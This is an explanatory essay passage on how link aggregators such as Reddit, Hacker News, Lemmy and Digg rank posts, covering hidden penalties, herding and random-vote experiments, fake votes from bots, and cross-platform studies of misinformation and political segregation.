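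Miller (2015), in *Deriving the Reddit Formula*, worked out what sort of visitor Reddit's formula would suit. The model assumes that people gain from a new link they like, lose equally from a new link they dislike, and get nothing from one they have already seen. For a link with U upvotes and D downvotes, the expected benefit of showing it is:

(U − D) / (U + D + 2) × e^(−t/S)

Here t is the link's age and S is the average time between a person's visits. The fraction estimates how much more likely the visitor is to like the link than to dislike it, and the second part is the chance that the visitor hasn't seen it yet. Taking logarithms gives a formula very close to Reddit's, with S equal to 5.43 hours. In this model, a link moves down because regular visitors have probably seen it, regardless of how reliable it is. Miller acknowledges that the method removes exceptionally good links too quickly.

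Reddit's version also does not divide by the total number of votes. A link with 1,000 upvotes and 900 downvotes therefore gets the same score as one with 100 upvotes and no downvotes, if both were posted at the same time. Miller considered this a flaw because it favours links that attract a lot of votes, even when many are negative.

Lemmy, an open-source alternative to Reddit that runs on many separate servers, combines the two approaches. According to its *Ranking Algorithm*, Lemmy adds 3 to a post's net votes, takes the logarithm, and divides by the same power of age as Hacker News. It uses the logarithm because votes tend to attract more votes. But with the effect of votes reduced and the decay still this steep, age matters far more than votes. A five-hour-old post would need more than a million net votes to overtake a one-hour-old post with 20, so over a few hours the "Hot" page is nearly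 chronological. A "Scaled" option also divides by the logarithm of a community's monthly active users, which gives a post from a community of 100 people about twice the score of an equally popular one from a community of 10,000.

Minor choices in the code can have large effects. Until a correction in 2023, a Lemmy post with two more downvotes than upvotes scored zero, and the routine that updated the rankings skipped everything with that score. A couple of early downvotes could therefore leave a post stuck at the bottom. Lemmy (2023) explained the fault in a note beside the new code.

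### Penalties that voters don't see

On Hacker News, penalties can matter more than votes. Shirriff estimated that about 20 percent of front-page stories and 38 percent of second-page stories carried a penalty. Links to many popular sites, including YouTube, GitHub and *The Guardian*, appeared to lose 20 to 75 percent of their score automatically. One suggested reason is that several people often submit the same popular story at once, which gives it more votes than it would otherwise earn. Multiplying a score by 0.4 has the same effect as counting each vote as about a third of a vote. This penalty would cut the score of the 20-vote story in the earlier example from 1.46 to 0.58, well below the older story's score.

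Shirriff inferred these penalties from stories that ranked lower than their votes and age predicted, and couldn't tell whether moderators or user flags had caused them. The figures are also thirteen years old, and Hacker News has since dropped a penalty on headlines containing "NSA". But the site's founder, Paul Graham, published code that confirms such penalties existed. *How Hacker News ranking algorithm works* (2015) reprints the code, with multipliers of 0.17 for stories marked as lightweight and 0.001 for stories marked for burial.

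The software also penalizes arguments. Shirriff found that it lowered a story's score once the story had at least 40 comments and more comments than votes. The published code multiplies the score by the square of the ratio of votes to comments, so a story with 40 votes and 80 comments would keep a quarter of its score. Shirriff suspected that the real penalty was harsher. An article about Chromebooks dropped from fifth place to 22nd the moment it received its 40th comment.

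This rule is close to the opposite of X's approach, where predicted replies raise a post's score. A furious argument would help the angry post about the school board on X but might push it down on Hacker News. But the rule responds to the number of comments, not their content. A reader of Shirriff's article complained that the rule had pushed down honest posts about gender that were producing good discussions.

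These penalties meet the strict test for friction applied earlier to X's rules, because they rank a link lower than its votes and age alone would. They are also as hard for users to notice as a demotion on Facebook. Shirriff's own article was penalized within minutes of reaching the front page, where it would otherwise have ranked fifth. Software meant to catch groups of people voting for one another's links had flagged it by mistake.

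Comments don't count against a post on Reddit's r/popular, a page that collects busy posts from across the site. Chan, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media*, recorded the page's top 100 posts every two minutes for about eleven months in 2022 and 2023. All users saw the posts in the same order, and a post stayed in the top 100 for 6.1 hours on average. In a sample of 10,000 posts, recent comments helped a post climb and stay on the page longer, and climbing brought in more comments. A shared page can therefore have the same feedback between ranking and engagement as a personalised feed. Chan and colleagues found no clear evidence that toxic comments, or comments that moderators removed, kept posts on the page longer. They compared similar posts rather than running an experiment, so something they didn't measure, such as the importance of a news event,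 may explain part of the effect.

Digg was also less of a pure aggregator because its users could follow one another. About half the voters in the 2009 data had named friends on the site, whose activity they could watch. A vote could therefore bring a story to the attention of the voter's followers, much as a reshare does.

### Reddit moves towards recommendations

A Reddit user's home page once showed only posts from subreddits they had joined, so anyone who left them all saw an empty page. Users personalised the page themselves by choosing which subreddits to join. The company later added machine learning to the home feed on phones. Social Media Today quotes Reddit's promise to rank "posts that we think you'll enjoy the most", based on users' votes, subscriptions, comments and other activity.

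On October 28, 2026, Reddit announced a larger change, splitting the home page into two feeds. "For You" combines posts from communities a user has joined with recommendations based on the user's interests and activity (Slashdot, *Reddit Is Getting a 'For You' Feed*, 2026). A separate "Following" tab shows posts from joined subreddits (Bell, *Reddit is adding a 'for you' feed for recommendations*, 2026). Hutchinson (2026), in *Reddit introduces For You feed*, says the new feed should make it easier to find things on the app. It could help people discover small subreddits they would enjoy, much as TikTok finds restaurant videos for people in Princeton. Hawkins (2026), in *Reddit Is Adding A Popular TikTok Feature, But Users Aren't Happy*, reports that users have reacted badly to the change.

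Reddit is now partly an aggregator and partly a recommendation engine. A vote on a subreddit's own page still helps rank a shared list, but on the For You feed the software also uses votes to predict what each user may want next. Results from r/popular in 2022 are therefore weak evidence of what someone sees on For You today.

Digg introduced a redesigned site in August 2010 and, according to Farquhar (2026) in *Digg v4 and lessons not learned*, lost 90 percent of its value and its users within six weeks. Its owners sold it off in parts in 2012. People still disagree about what went wrong. One commenter on Slashdot's *Digg Relaunch Fails* (2026) blames the company for letting its own algorithm decide what people could see and for filling the site with advertising.

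### When votes become cheap

In 2025, Rose bought Digg back with Reddit co-founder Alexis Ohanian. The new site had communities, replies, upvotes and downvotes, and Popular Science's *Digg is back to take on Reddit* describes it as an attempt to repeat Reddit's success. The site opened to the public on January 14, 2026 and closed two months later, according to TechSpot (2026).

Digg's chief executive, Justin Mezzell, mainly blamed bots. In a statement quoted by Slashdot, he said that spammers had arrived within hours because links from Digg still carried weight in Google's search results, and that sophisticated AI agents and automated accounts followed. Digg banned tens of thousands of accounts and brought in outside security firms, but still couldn't tell which votes and comments were real. Mezzell wrote that a community platform is built on being able to trust them.

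Bots may not have been the only reason. The Daily Dot reports that Digg's account on X said the company hadn't yet found the right "product-market fit", which usually means that too few people wanted the product. Slashdot's readers had simpler complaints, such as having to enter an emailed code at every login. Mezzell had an interest in blaming outsiders, and the number of banned accounts doesn't show how much of the voting was fake. But the problem he describes is serious for any site that ranks by votes.

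Aggregators treat 20 votes as coming from 20 people who each looked at a link and liked it. Scores decay steeply as links age, which helps new links but also makes early fake votes especially valuable. Under Hacker News's formula, 20 votes in the first hour can beat 100 votes over five hours, so a small group of fake accounts could raise a link's rank considerably if the site failed to catch them. Fake engagement is also a problem for recommendation engines, but on X it works less directly because the main score doesn't count a post's likes.

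AI also makes it easier to write comments that look human. Slashdot readers disagree about how well this works. One finds AI spam painfully obvious, while another says people on Reddit now accuse anyone who writes too well of being a bot. Both could be right, since people notice the clumsy bots and can only guess about the rest. Moderators who remove posts just for sounding artificial will also remove some careful human writing.

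Some communities have responded by making it harder to join. The same readers say Slashdot has restricted new accounts, but they disagree about whether it has stopped accepting them or asks applicants to explain what they would contribute. Lobsters, another link aggregator, requires an invitation and records who invited whom, which gives members a reason to be careful about whom they invite. The forum Something Awful charges $10 for an account, and one reader credits the fee, together with human moderators, with keeping out most spam. The fee is small for one person but adds up for someone who wants thousands of accounts. Another reader predicted that somebody would still happily spend $5,000 on bots to advertise or to discredit the voting.

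These barriers may also keep out an expert who wants to correct one false claim but won't pay $10 or wait for an invitation. A site that admits few newcomers will slowly lose the volunteers who vote and moderate.

Digg returned in May 2026 as a service that ranks news about AI. According to 9to5Mac, it works out which stories matter by following the posts of a thousand leading figures in the field. Choosing whom to follow makes it harder for large numbers of new accounts to affect the ranking, but it also gives Digg much of the power that Slashdot's editors have and that the original Digg gave to its users.

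## Does voting bring better content to the top?

Voting for a link takes a small effort and brings the voter no direct reward, so a vote should be better evidence of quality than the time someone spends looking at a post. But votes are good evidence only if enough people vote and make up their own minds first, and there is reason to doubt that either condition holds on Reddit.

### Few voters, often in a hurry

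Glenski, Johnston and Weninger (2015), in *Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces*, estimate that only 0.25 percent of Reddit's daily visitors vote on the items they view, though they acknowledge that their data don't show this directly. In a follow-up, *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, Glenski and Weninger (2016) rely instead on a rule of thumb that about a tenth of a site's users do anything besides read. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, but by either one, a small minority chooses what everyone else sees.

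Many voters don't look closely either. *The Ranking Effect* (Chan, Saha and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which Reddit users voted on 73 percent of posts without reading the content. That hardly matters for a joke that fits in the title, but at that rate most votes on the story about lead in school drinking water would be based on the headline alone.

Most submissions get almost no votes. In Glenski and Weninger's data, at least half of Reddit posts finished with a score of 2 or less, and most comments never received a vote. Some of the neglected posts were probably dull, but not all. Eric Gilbert, who taught a course on online communities at Georgia Tech, heard students complain that links they had posted on Reddit got little attention but did well when somebody else posted them later. Nieman Lab reports that when Gilbert checked, 52 percent of the links that became popular had already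 appeared on the site at least once. Olson (2015), in *Over half of all reddit posts go completely ignored*, points out that Gilbert studied only r/pics, a subreddit for images.

The second submitter may have chosen a better title or a better time of day. Gilbert found that most resubmitted links had a new title, though it usually kept most of the old one's words. Erik Martin, then Reddit's general manager, told Nieman Lab that the site exists for its readers, so it isn't necessarily bad if a link becomes popular on the third attempt. "The truly remarkable stuff doesn't have a problem," he said. Gilbert's figure can't confirm that, because he started from links that eventually succeeded and so didn't count good links that failed once and were never resubmitted.

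Reposting rescues some submissions that voters overlook at first. Stoddard (2015), in *Popularity and Quality in Social News Aggregators*, examined 61,110 YouTube videos from 2012 that users submitted to r/videos, 11,297 of them more than once. Among the videos that became popular on Reddit and had over a million views on YouTube, only 59 percent succeeded on their first submission. Users submitted videos with over a million views 3.6 times on average, compared with 1.5 times for all videos. So second chances go mainly to material already famous elsewhere, and a local newspaper's report is unlikely to get as many.

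### What one random vote can do

Some of a popular link's votes may come from herding, in which people follow earlier votes instead of judging for themselves. Herding is hard to detect in ordinary voting records because a comment with many early upvotes may simply be good. Researchers have therefore added votes at random, so that the added votes are unrelated to quality.

*Social Influence Bias* (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, 2013) reports a five-month experiment on 101,281 comments at an unnamed news aggregator. Some comments started with one extra upvote, some with one extra downvote, and the rest with neither. The extra upvote made the next viewer 32 percent more likely to vote the comment up, and it raised final scores by 25 percent on average. According to *The Problem With Online Ratings*, Aral's own account of the work in MIT Sloan Management Review, it also made a comment 30 percent more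 likely to reach a score of 10, on a site where the average was 1.9.

The random downvotes had no lasting effect on average. They attracted more downvotes, but even more upvotes from people who apparently thought the comment deserved better. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, describes this as some users herding and others correcting, with the two cancelling out. Aral adds that friends were quick to upvote a badly rated comment.

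The three researchers used records that followed the same users over time to check whether an early upvote also worked by attracting cheerful people who upvote everything. They found little sign that different kinds of people were voting, but the users who did vote were more favourable than before. MIT News reports that herding appeared in politics, business, and culture and society, but not in economics, IT, "fun" or general news. Duncan Watts, who was not involved in the study, asked whether the bias towards positive votes was specific to that site.

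Glenski and Weninger's experiment on Reddit tested whether a single vote affects the later score of a post or comment. Between September 2013 and January 2014, their software picked a new post every two minutes and voted it up, voted it down or left it alone. A second program did the same with comments. The votes came after a random delay of up to an hour, and the researchers recorded the scores four days later, excluding their own vote. The experiment covered 93,019 posts. The paper's list of groups gives 96,486 comments, but its introduction gives 128,316.

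| Experiment | Items | Effect of one upvote on average final score | Effect of one downvote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muchnik and colleagues | Comments on an unnamed aggregator | +25% | No lasting effect |
| Glenski and Weninger | Reddit posts | +11% | −5% |
| Glenski and Weninger | Reddit comments | No clear effect | −37% |

On Reddit, users did not make up for unfair downvotes. The most likely reason is that the two sites displayed comments differently. The unnamed site listed comments by age, so a downvoted comment stayed in place and people could still see it and object. Reddit sorts comments by votes and, at the time, showed only the top 200 by default, so a single downvote could push a comment out of sight in a long discussion. Slashdot's moderators seem to have left many unfair downgrades alone for much the same reason. Reddit also had hardly any friendships between users, so there were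 few friends to step in. Glenski and Weninger can't test whether the display of comments explains the difference, because they didn't record where each comment stood on the page.

The effects were also uneven, which the averages don't show. An extra upvote left the median Reddit post at a score of 2, but made a post 24.6 percent more likely to reach 2,000. An extra downvote lowered the median to 1, but didn't reduce a post's chance of becoming a huge hit. Timing mattered less than the researchers had expected. A vote on a post had much the same effect after an hour as it did immediately, though votes on comments lost much of their influence after about half an hour.

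Any lasting effect of a random vote is an error in the ranking. But an 11 percent shift is small compared with the difference between a post with 2 points and one with 2,000. These experiments show that scores contain some luck, but not how much, because they didn't measure the quality of the posts.

### Estimating quality apart from position

Stoddard attempted that measurement for Hacker News and five large subreddits. He defined an article's quality as the score it would get if equal numbers of people saw every article and nobody could see the votes so far. To estimate it, he recorded votes and positions every ten minutes for about two weeks in 2014 and fitted this model:

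expected votes in ten minutes = e^(position + quality + a × age + b × log(score))

Each position on the page and each article has its own value. The other two terms account for interest fading with age and for people following the displayed score. Because all the terms are in the exponent, their effects multiply. Suppose ten times as many people look at the top position as at the thirtieth. An article that gets 40 votes in ten minutes at the top would then have the same estimated quality as one of the same age and score that gets 4 in ten minutes at the thirtieth. The model can learn each position's value because articles move. If nearly every article's votes fall sharply as it moves down the page, the change in position is probably responsible.

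Stoddard had no true measure of quality on either site, so he tested the method on data from MusicLab, an experiment by Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts in which visitors could listen to unknown songs and download the ones they liked. Each visitor entered one of nine separate "worlds". In eight of them, the site ranked songs by the number of downloads in that world and showed the totals. In the ninth, the order was random and the totals were hidden. Except for the very best and worst songs, a song could be a hit in one world and flop in another. Using data from only the eight ranked worlds, Stoddard's method predicted the relative success of songs in the ninth very well.

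He then compared estimated quality with final scores. A correlation of 1 would mean that ranking articles by either measure gave the same order. The correlation was 0.80 on Hacker News and 0.75 on r/todayilearned, where people post surprising facts. It was 0.63 on both r/videos and r/pics, 0.59 on r/news and 0.54 on r/worldnews. Few mediocre articles became great hits, and few excellent ones ended with low scores. Stoddard had expected a weaker relationship. But the two news subreddits are the most relevant to information quality, and their correlations were close to the 0.57 for MusicLab songs.

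Some of this agreement may arise because Stoddard derived both quality and popularity from the same votes. For r/news and r/pics, he also had to leave out the term for the displayed score, because the full model implied that people looked at posts in places 200 to 300 more than at those in the first 50. His quality estimates for those subreddits may therefore partly reflect herding.

The larger limit is that the method only works for articles that stay visible long enough to collect votes in several positions. Users submitted about 5,000 articles to Hacker News during the study, but the result covers only the 1,500 that reached the main ranking. It shows that voters sorted articles fairly well once a reasonable number of people had seen them, which is compatible with Gilbert's finding that voters often overlooked good links at the start.

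Stoddard's own data show how arbitrary that start could be. He looked at Hacker News articles that entered the main ranking with exactly three votes, within half an hour of submission. Whether they started on the first page or a later one depended on the age and votes of the other articles at that moment. Those that started on the first page finished with a median of 35 votes, compared with 5 for those that started on the second.

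### How a ranking turns early luck into popularity

Nematzadeh, Ciampaglia and colleagues (2017), in *How algorithmic popularity bias hinders or promotes quality*, used a simulation to work out when this kind of feedback does harm. Each item has a fixed quality between 0 and 1, and all items start equally popular. Simulated users then make a million choices, one after another. With probability β, a user chooses by popularity, and the chance of picking the r-th most popular item is proportional to 1/r^α. Otherwise, the chance of picking an item is proportional to its quality.

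The exponent α measures how reluctant people are to look down the list. A user going by popularity is a tenth as likely to choose the tenth item as the first when α is 1, and a hundredth as likely when α is 2.

The average quality of what users choose is 2/3 if they ignore popularity and 1/2, the same as choosing at random, if they follow only popularity. The highest average, above 2/3, came when α was 1 and users followed popularity about 40 percent of the time. Independent choices gradually moved good items up the ranking, and the users who followed the ranking then concentrated on those items instead of spreading their choices over mediocre ones.

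Voting brought better content to the top only when people looked far enough down the list. The parameter α sets how strongly users who go by popularity favor higher-ranked items. When α was 2, the first few items to get ahead, often by luck, drew most of the later popularity-based choices, and average quality stopped improving early. When α was close to 0, these users chose almost at random, so the ranking added nothing.

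Filippo Menczer, one of the researchers, was more pessimistic in Nieman Lab's *How “engagement” makes you vulnerable to manipulation and misinformation on social media* (2021). He wrote that ranking by popularity is generally more likely to lower quality, because engagement is a noisy signal when few people have seen an item, and the software then amplifies the noise. His account fits most of the simulated settings but leaves out those in which popularity helped.

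*Reconciling the Quality vs Popularity Dichotomy in Online Cultural Markets* (Gaeta, Garetto and colleagues, 2022) also finds a harmful and a benign case, using a model in which users can compare quality only within a small random set of items. The popularity ranking ends up matching quality perfectly if popularity is used sensibly and users make a little effort to tell good items from bad. Real content has no fixed, agreed quality for voters to detect, so the perfect match is a feature of the model. In practice, the few people who browse Reddit's New page matter a great deal, because they supply judgements that don't depend on the ranking.

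The simulation by Nematzadeh and colleagues is also a reason for caution about Stoddard's correlations. When simulated users looked only at the top of the list, popularity and quality could correlate closely across all items even though the few at the top were poor. On a real site, most visitors read those top few. Stoddard found few mediocre hits, but he discarded the data from the top five places in each subreddit. A lucky link does less harm on a real aggregator than in the model, where items never age. On Reddit or Hacker News, it sinks within a day or two, although by then the better link it displaced is old as well.

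### Rank changes what people look at

Early luck may influence later voters by changing which posts they notice or what they think of them. Chan and colleagues separated these possibilities in an experiment with 585 American Reddit users. Participants saw three sets of ten posts from r/popular, each as a screenshot. For each set, they chose up to three posts they wanted to read more about, then rated six of the ten for relevance, quality and whether they seemed exaggerated or misleading. The researchers rotated the order, so that the same post appeared first for some people and eighth for others, and hid the vote and comment counts from about half of the participants.

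The odds that a participant would pick a post were about 40 percent lower in the bottom half of the list than in first place. Almost nobody was aware of this. When asked how they had chosen, 94 percent mentioned the content and 4.6 percent mentioned the position. But rank made no detectable difference to how highly people rated a post.

The visible counts made no detectable difference either, to the choices or to the ratings. This seems to contradict Muchnik and colleagues, who found that a single vote changed people's opinions. But every post in the screenshots was already popular, so participants may have learned no more from one large count than from another. When a comment has a score of 2, one vote is most of what anybody knows about its reception. The tasks also differed. Participants in the Reddit study were paid to rate posts on a screenshot, while casual visitors may rely more on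 the counts and would probably be less likely to reach the eighth post.

The MusicLab results suggest the same conclusion as the Reddit screenshots. Stoddard cites an analysis by Coco Krumme and colleagues, who found that a song's popularity affected whether people listened to it, but not whether they downloaded it after hearing it.

### When votes inform and when they echo

If a link's rank mainly affects how many people look at it, votes from those who do look are still informative, even on a site with a strong bias towards the top of the page. But vote totals are misleading when links have had audiences of different sizes. Twenty votes from 200 viewers are a better sign of quality than 100 votes from 10,000. Hacker News's formula and Reddit's old one both count votes without counting viewers. The companies could correct for this more easily than Stoddard could, because they can record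 which posts appeared on each visitor's screen.

Liu, Wang and Lee (2025), in *Counterfactual Voting Adjustment for Quality Assessment and Fairer Voting in Online Platforms*, developed such a correction for 120 communities on StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. It estimates how people would have voted on an answer if it had been at the top of the page with an even split of earlier votes. An upvote for an answer far down the page therefore counts for more than an upvote for the top answer. The corrected rankings matched the tone of users' comments and judgements of quality more closely than the site's own rankings did, but an AI model, GPT-4o, assessed both the tone and the quality. The method also assumes that length is the only feature of an answer that influences people before they read it.

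Voters can agree without copying one another. Liu and colleagues found strong conformity on the mathematics sites, where people can check a proof for themselves and may agree because the answer is right. The politics and philosophy sites showed less conformity but more sensitivity to what was already popular. Voting on news stories is probably more like voting on those sites, since few readers can check, for example, whether the water contains lead.

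In 2013 Reddit let moderators hide the scores of new comments for a set time, to reduce what it called "bandwagon voting". A hidden score can't sway anyone's opinion directly, but if votes still decide the order of the comments, an early downvote can move a comment to where few people will find it.

Even with these corrections, votes measure approval rather than accuracy, and even Stoddard's estimates of quality measure only what people would approve of under fair conditions. Showing how popular an article is may make this problem worse. In Fakey, a game built by Menczer's laboratory, players see a simulated news feed and earn points for sharing reliable articles and flagging doubtful ones for fact-checking. When players could see that many others had engaged with an article from an unreliable source, they were more likely to like or share it and less likely to flag it.

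## Do aggregators carry better information than algorithmic feeds?

An aggregator's votes can be flawed and still do better than a recommendation engine. Several research groups have compared platforms directly, and Reddit usually does well. But other aggregators do very badly, and in one prominent comparison YouTube, which relies heavily on recommendations, did slightly better than Reddit.

### Unreliable news about COVID-19

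Cinelli, Quattrociocchi and colleagues (2020), in *The COVID-19 social media infodemic*, collected 1.3 million posts and 7.5 million comments about COVID-19 from five platforms between January 1 and February 14, 2020. One was Gab, a Twitter-like site with very little moderation and a mostly far-right user base. They classified news sites as reliable or unreliable using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, which assesses outlets' accuracy and political leaning. They then divided the average number of reactions to a post with an unreliable link by the average for a post with a reliable one, so a ratio below 1 means that posts with unreliable links drew fewer reactions on average.

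| Platform | Unreliable share of rated links | Reactions to an unreliable post relative to a reliable one | Total reactions to unreliable posts per 100 to reliable posts | Fitted reproduction number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | 6.4% | 0.35 | 2.5 | 1.56–1.70 |
| Reddit | 4.5% | 0.55 | 2.6 | 1.44–1.51 |
| Twitter | 10% | 0.97 | 10.7 | 1.65–2.06 |
| Gab | 38% | 3.9 | 272 | 1.42–1.52 |

The platforms' ratios don't follow their order of friction. Relative to reliable posts, unreliable posts drew fewer reactions each on YouTube than on Reddit, even though a Reddit link had to win votes first. Reddit's smaller share of unreliable links almost cancels out this difference. In total, unreliable posts drew about 2.5 reactions for every 100 to reliable posts on both sites.

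Neither site's figures are very firm. Media Bias/Fact Check had ratings for 55 percent of the links on Reddit but only 3.5 percent of those on YouTube, and a rating of a linked website doesn't cover what someone says in the video. The published percentages imply that the Reddit ratio is based on only about 250 unreliable posts.

The reproduction numbers give little support to the case for friction, even though Reddit's is lower than YouTube's or Twitter's. Cinelli and colleagues fitted them to the growth in the number of people posting about COVID-19, accurately or not, rather than to reshares, and some of those people must have started after watching the television news. Gab's number is as low as Reddit's, although Gab had by far the worst information. Within each platform, reliable and unreliable posts grew at the same pace. The numbers also depend heavily on the model. A standard epidemic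 model puts Twitter between 4.0 and 5.1 and Instagram above 100, which the researchers call unrealistic.

### A different topic reverses the order

*Platform Sorting Drives Ideological Fragmentation in the Social Media Ecosystem* (Di Martino, Galeazzi and colleagues, 2026) used ratings from the same organisation to study links about the 2020 and 2024 US presidential elections. It reported the share of rated links that went to questionable sites and the share of engagement those links received. These shares give a ratio much like the one in the COVID-19 study. On YouTube in 2020, for example, questionable sites accounted for 35 percent of links and 64 percent of engagement, so a questionable link drew about 3.3 times as much engagement as a reliable one.

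| Platform | COVID-19, early 2020 | US election, 2020 | US election, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 0.55 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Twitter/X | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| Facebook | – | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| YouTube | 0.35 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| Bluesky | – | – | 0.30 |
| Truth Social | – | – | 1.5 |

YouTube went from the best of the platforms to the worst when the topic changed from a virus to an election. Much of the change comes from Fox News, which received 49 percent of all engagement in YouTube's 2020 data and which Media Bias/Fact Check classes as questionable. If it were not classed as questionable, the questionable share of YouTube's engagement would have been about 15 percent instead of 64. The combined expert ratings in *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news* put Fox's website in the middle of the scale.

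Reddit's excellent result also needs careful interpretation. The election data for Reddit come only from r/politics, while the COVID-19 study searched for keywords. Di Martino and colleagues also measured engagement on Reddit as a post's comments plus its score, which subtracts downvotes, whereas engagement on the other platforms can only go up. The ratio for Reddit is therefore lower for any link that r/politics users dislike. This partly reflects a real advantage of the design, because Reddit users can push a bad link down the page. But r/politics leans left, and many of the most shared questionable sites, such as Breitbart, lean right, so users may have downvoted these links for their politics rather than their accuracy.

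### Similar designs, very different news

Votes and a shared page do not seem to be enough to protect people from unreliable news, since some aggregators carry far more of it than others. *Ideological Fragmentation of the Social Media Ecosystem* (Di Martino, Galeazzi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine platforms during the 2020 campaign. Three of them, Reddit, Voat and Scored, are community sites where a post is often just a link. Questionable sites made up 3 percent of the links on Reddit, 42 percent on Voat and 78 percent on Scored.

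The three sites attracted very different people. Communities devoted to the QAnon conspiracy theory moved to Voat after Reddit banned them. On Scored, 58 percent of the links went to Patriots.Win, a forum that appeared after Reddit banned r/The_Donald, a subreddit for supporters of Donald Trump.

Quality varied just as widely within Reddit. On r/The_Donald, about 75 percent of shared news came from outlets in the lower half of the scale for factual reporting, according to *Make Reddit Great Again* (2022). On r/politics in 2020, only 4 percent of rated links went to questionable sites. The two measures differ, but not nearly enough to explain the gap between the communities.

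Algorithmic feeds vary almost as much. *Uncertainty-Aware Estimation of Mis/Disinformation Prevalence on Social Media* (2026) puts the prevalence of misinformation at 20.1 percent on TikTok, 11.9 percent on Facebook, 8.7 percent on X, just under 7 percent on both YouTube and Instagram, and 1.3 percent on LinkedIn. Accounting for uncertainty from the method of collecting posts widens the range for TikTok from 18–23 percent to 13–26 percent. People on LinkedIn post under their real names in front of employers, which may discourage falsehoods more than any feature of the ranking does.

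Who joins a platform may therefore matter more than how it ranks posts. Mohsen Mosleh, Jennifer Allen and David Rand examined about 11 million posts from seven platforms in January 2024 for *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news*. News quality was lower on average on platforms where the shared news leaned further right, with a correlation of −0.93. Biased quality ratings are unlikely to explain this, because politically balanced groups of ordinary people give similar ratings. Seven platforms are a small sample, and none is an aggregator. But a comparison between left-leaning Reddit and a more mixed platform would favour Reddit even if both ranked posts identically.

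The mix of people also changes over time. Questionable sites rose from 18 percent of Twitter's rated election links in 2020 to 30 percent in 2024, while on Bluesky, which attracted many people leaving Twitter, they made up 3 percent. Di Martino and colleagues followed 6,786 Twitter users who were active in both elections. Of those who leaned left in 2020, 96 percent still leaned left in 2024, and of those who leaned right, 87 percent still leaned right. The change therefore probably came more from users joining and leaving than from users changing their politics. However, the data for the two elections came from different collections, and Twitter changed its owner, moderation and ranking between them.

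### Why Reddit did not split into camps

Information quality is a different outcome from whether people mix with those who disagree with them. Cinelli, De Francisci Morales and colleagues (2021), in *The echo chamber effect on social media*, compared segregation on Facebook, Twitter, Reddit and Gab using more than 100 million pieces of content. They define an echo chamber as a setting in which people's views grow stronger through repeated contact with others who share them.

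They first gave each user a leaning from −1 to +1 by averaging the leanings of what the user posted or liked. On Twitter, Reddit and Gab, they usually used the political leaning of the news sites a person linked to. For a Facebook dataset on vaccines, they used likes on pages for or against vaccination. Someone who gave three likes to anti-vaccine pages (+1) and one to a pro-vaccine page (−1) would have a leaning of 0.5.

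Next, they mapped who was connected to whom and compared each person's leaning with the average leaning of their connections. They also used software to find clusters of closely connected users. Finally, they simulated a rumour spreading from one user at a time and recorded the average leaning of the people it reached.

On Facebook and Twitter, users were mostly connected to people who shared their leaning, and a simulated rumour mostly reached people who agreed with whoever started it. Reddit's users formed a single left-leaning community, and Gab's a single right-leaning one. On both sites, a simulated rumour reached much the same kind of audience regardless of who started it.

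That result could mean that Reddit and Gab bring different people together, but Cinelli and colleagues warn that it could equally mean that each dataset lies inside a single echo chamber. This is a serious possibility for Reddit, because they analysed r/politics, r/news and r/The_Donald separately. That method can't detect whether left-wing users gather in one subreddit and right-wing users in another.

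In *Quantifying social organization and political polarization in online platforms*, Waller and Anderson (2020) found that kind of split in 5.1 billion comments from about 10,000 subreddits. They placed subreddits close together if the same people commented in them, then drew a left–right line through the map using pairs of similar communities with opposite politics, such as r/democrats and r/Conservative. The most left-wing communities hosted 8 percent of all political discussion, but people who commented in them did 44 percent of their own political commenting there. For the most right-wing communities, the figures were 16 and 62 percent.

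This divide grew sharply around the 2016 election, and the increase was entirely on the right. Few users moved towards an extreme; most of the change came from new users and from existing ones who had not discussed politics before. Reddit made little use of personalised recommendations at the time, so most people found these communities for themselves. A site can therefore divide along political lines without a recommendation engine, though we can't tell from comments alone whether the two sides came to dislike each other more.

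The 2021 comparison has other weak points. Its Twitter datasets include only users active during one or two weeks starting in June 2016, while its Facebook datasets cover five to seven years from 2010. The researchers could assign a leaning to at least 90 percent of users on Facebook and Twitter, but to only 15 to 20 percent on Reddit and 13 percent on Gab. A connection on Twitter meant that one person followed another, whereas on Reddit it meant that one person had replied to another. People tend to follow those they like and often reply to those they want to argue with, so the Reddit network would probably look more mixed even if its users were just as divided.

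Because the topics differed between platforms, Cinelli and colleagues also compared general news on Facebook and Reddit, using the same ratings of news sites for both, and still found Facebook more segregated. They suggest this may be because users can adjust the feed on Reddit but not on Facebook or Twitter. But Gab's results resemble Reddit's even though its design resembles Twitter's, so its users are a more likely explanation for its single community.

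### Feeds without a recommendation engine

Differences between platforms can reflect their users as well as their design. *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news* compares posts by the same user, so a large following or a talent for catchy captions can't explain its results. On average, a link to one of the lowest-quality sites got a user about 7 percent more likes and reshares than a link to one of the highest-quality sites. Lower-quality links got more engagement on all seven platforms, including those that lean left.

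The pattern was particularly strong on Mastodon, which shows posts in chronological order. Ranking by engagement therefore can't be the whole cause, and readers' own preferences probably play a part. The gap came more from unusually low engagement with well-known newspapers such as *The New York Times* and *The Wall Street Journal* than from any unusually high engagement with the worst sites. People still shared far more high-quality than low-quality news in total.

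On X, lower-quality links also got more views, but this relationship was only a fifth as strong as the one between lower quality and engagement. X's software may have limited the reach of these posts, or the people who reshared them may have had few followers.

*Can We Fix Social Media?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) simulated a platform without a recommendation engine. Its 500 artificial users had political views and backgrounds taken from a survey of American voters, and a language model decided what each would post and repost and whom they would follow. After 10,000 steps, about 92 percent of connections were between users of the same party (an average of −0.84 on a scale where −1 means that all connections are within a party). A tenth of the posts received 90 percent of the reposts, and more partisan users had slightly more followers.

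Larooij and Törnberg argue that these problems arise even without a recommendation algorithm. But their basic version still recommended some posts, since half of each ten-post timeline was popular posts from accounts the user didn't follow. Their chronological version is a fairer test because it replaced those with the newest posts from such accounts. This version spread attention much more evenly, and the most-followed user had 56 followers instead of 203. But the users divided by party as much as before, and the link between partisanship and influence grew stronger. The researchers suggest that extreme posts may stand out more when the rest of the feed is bland.

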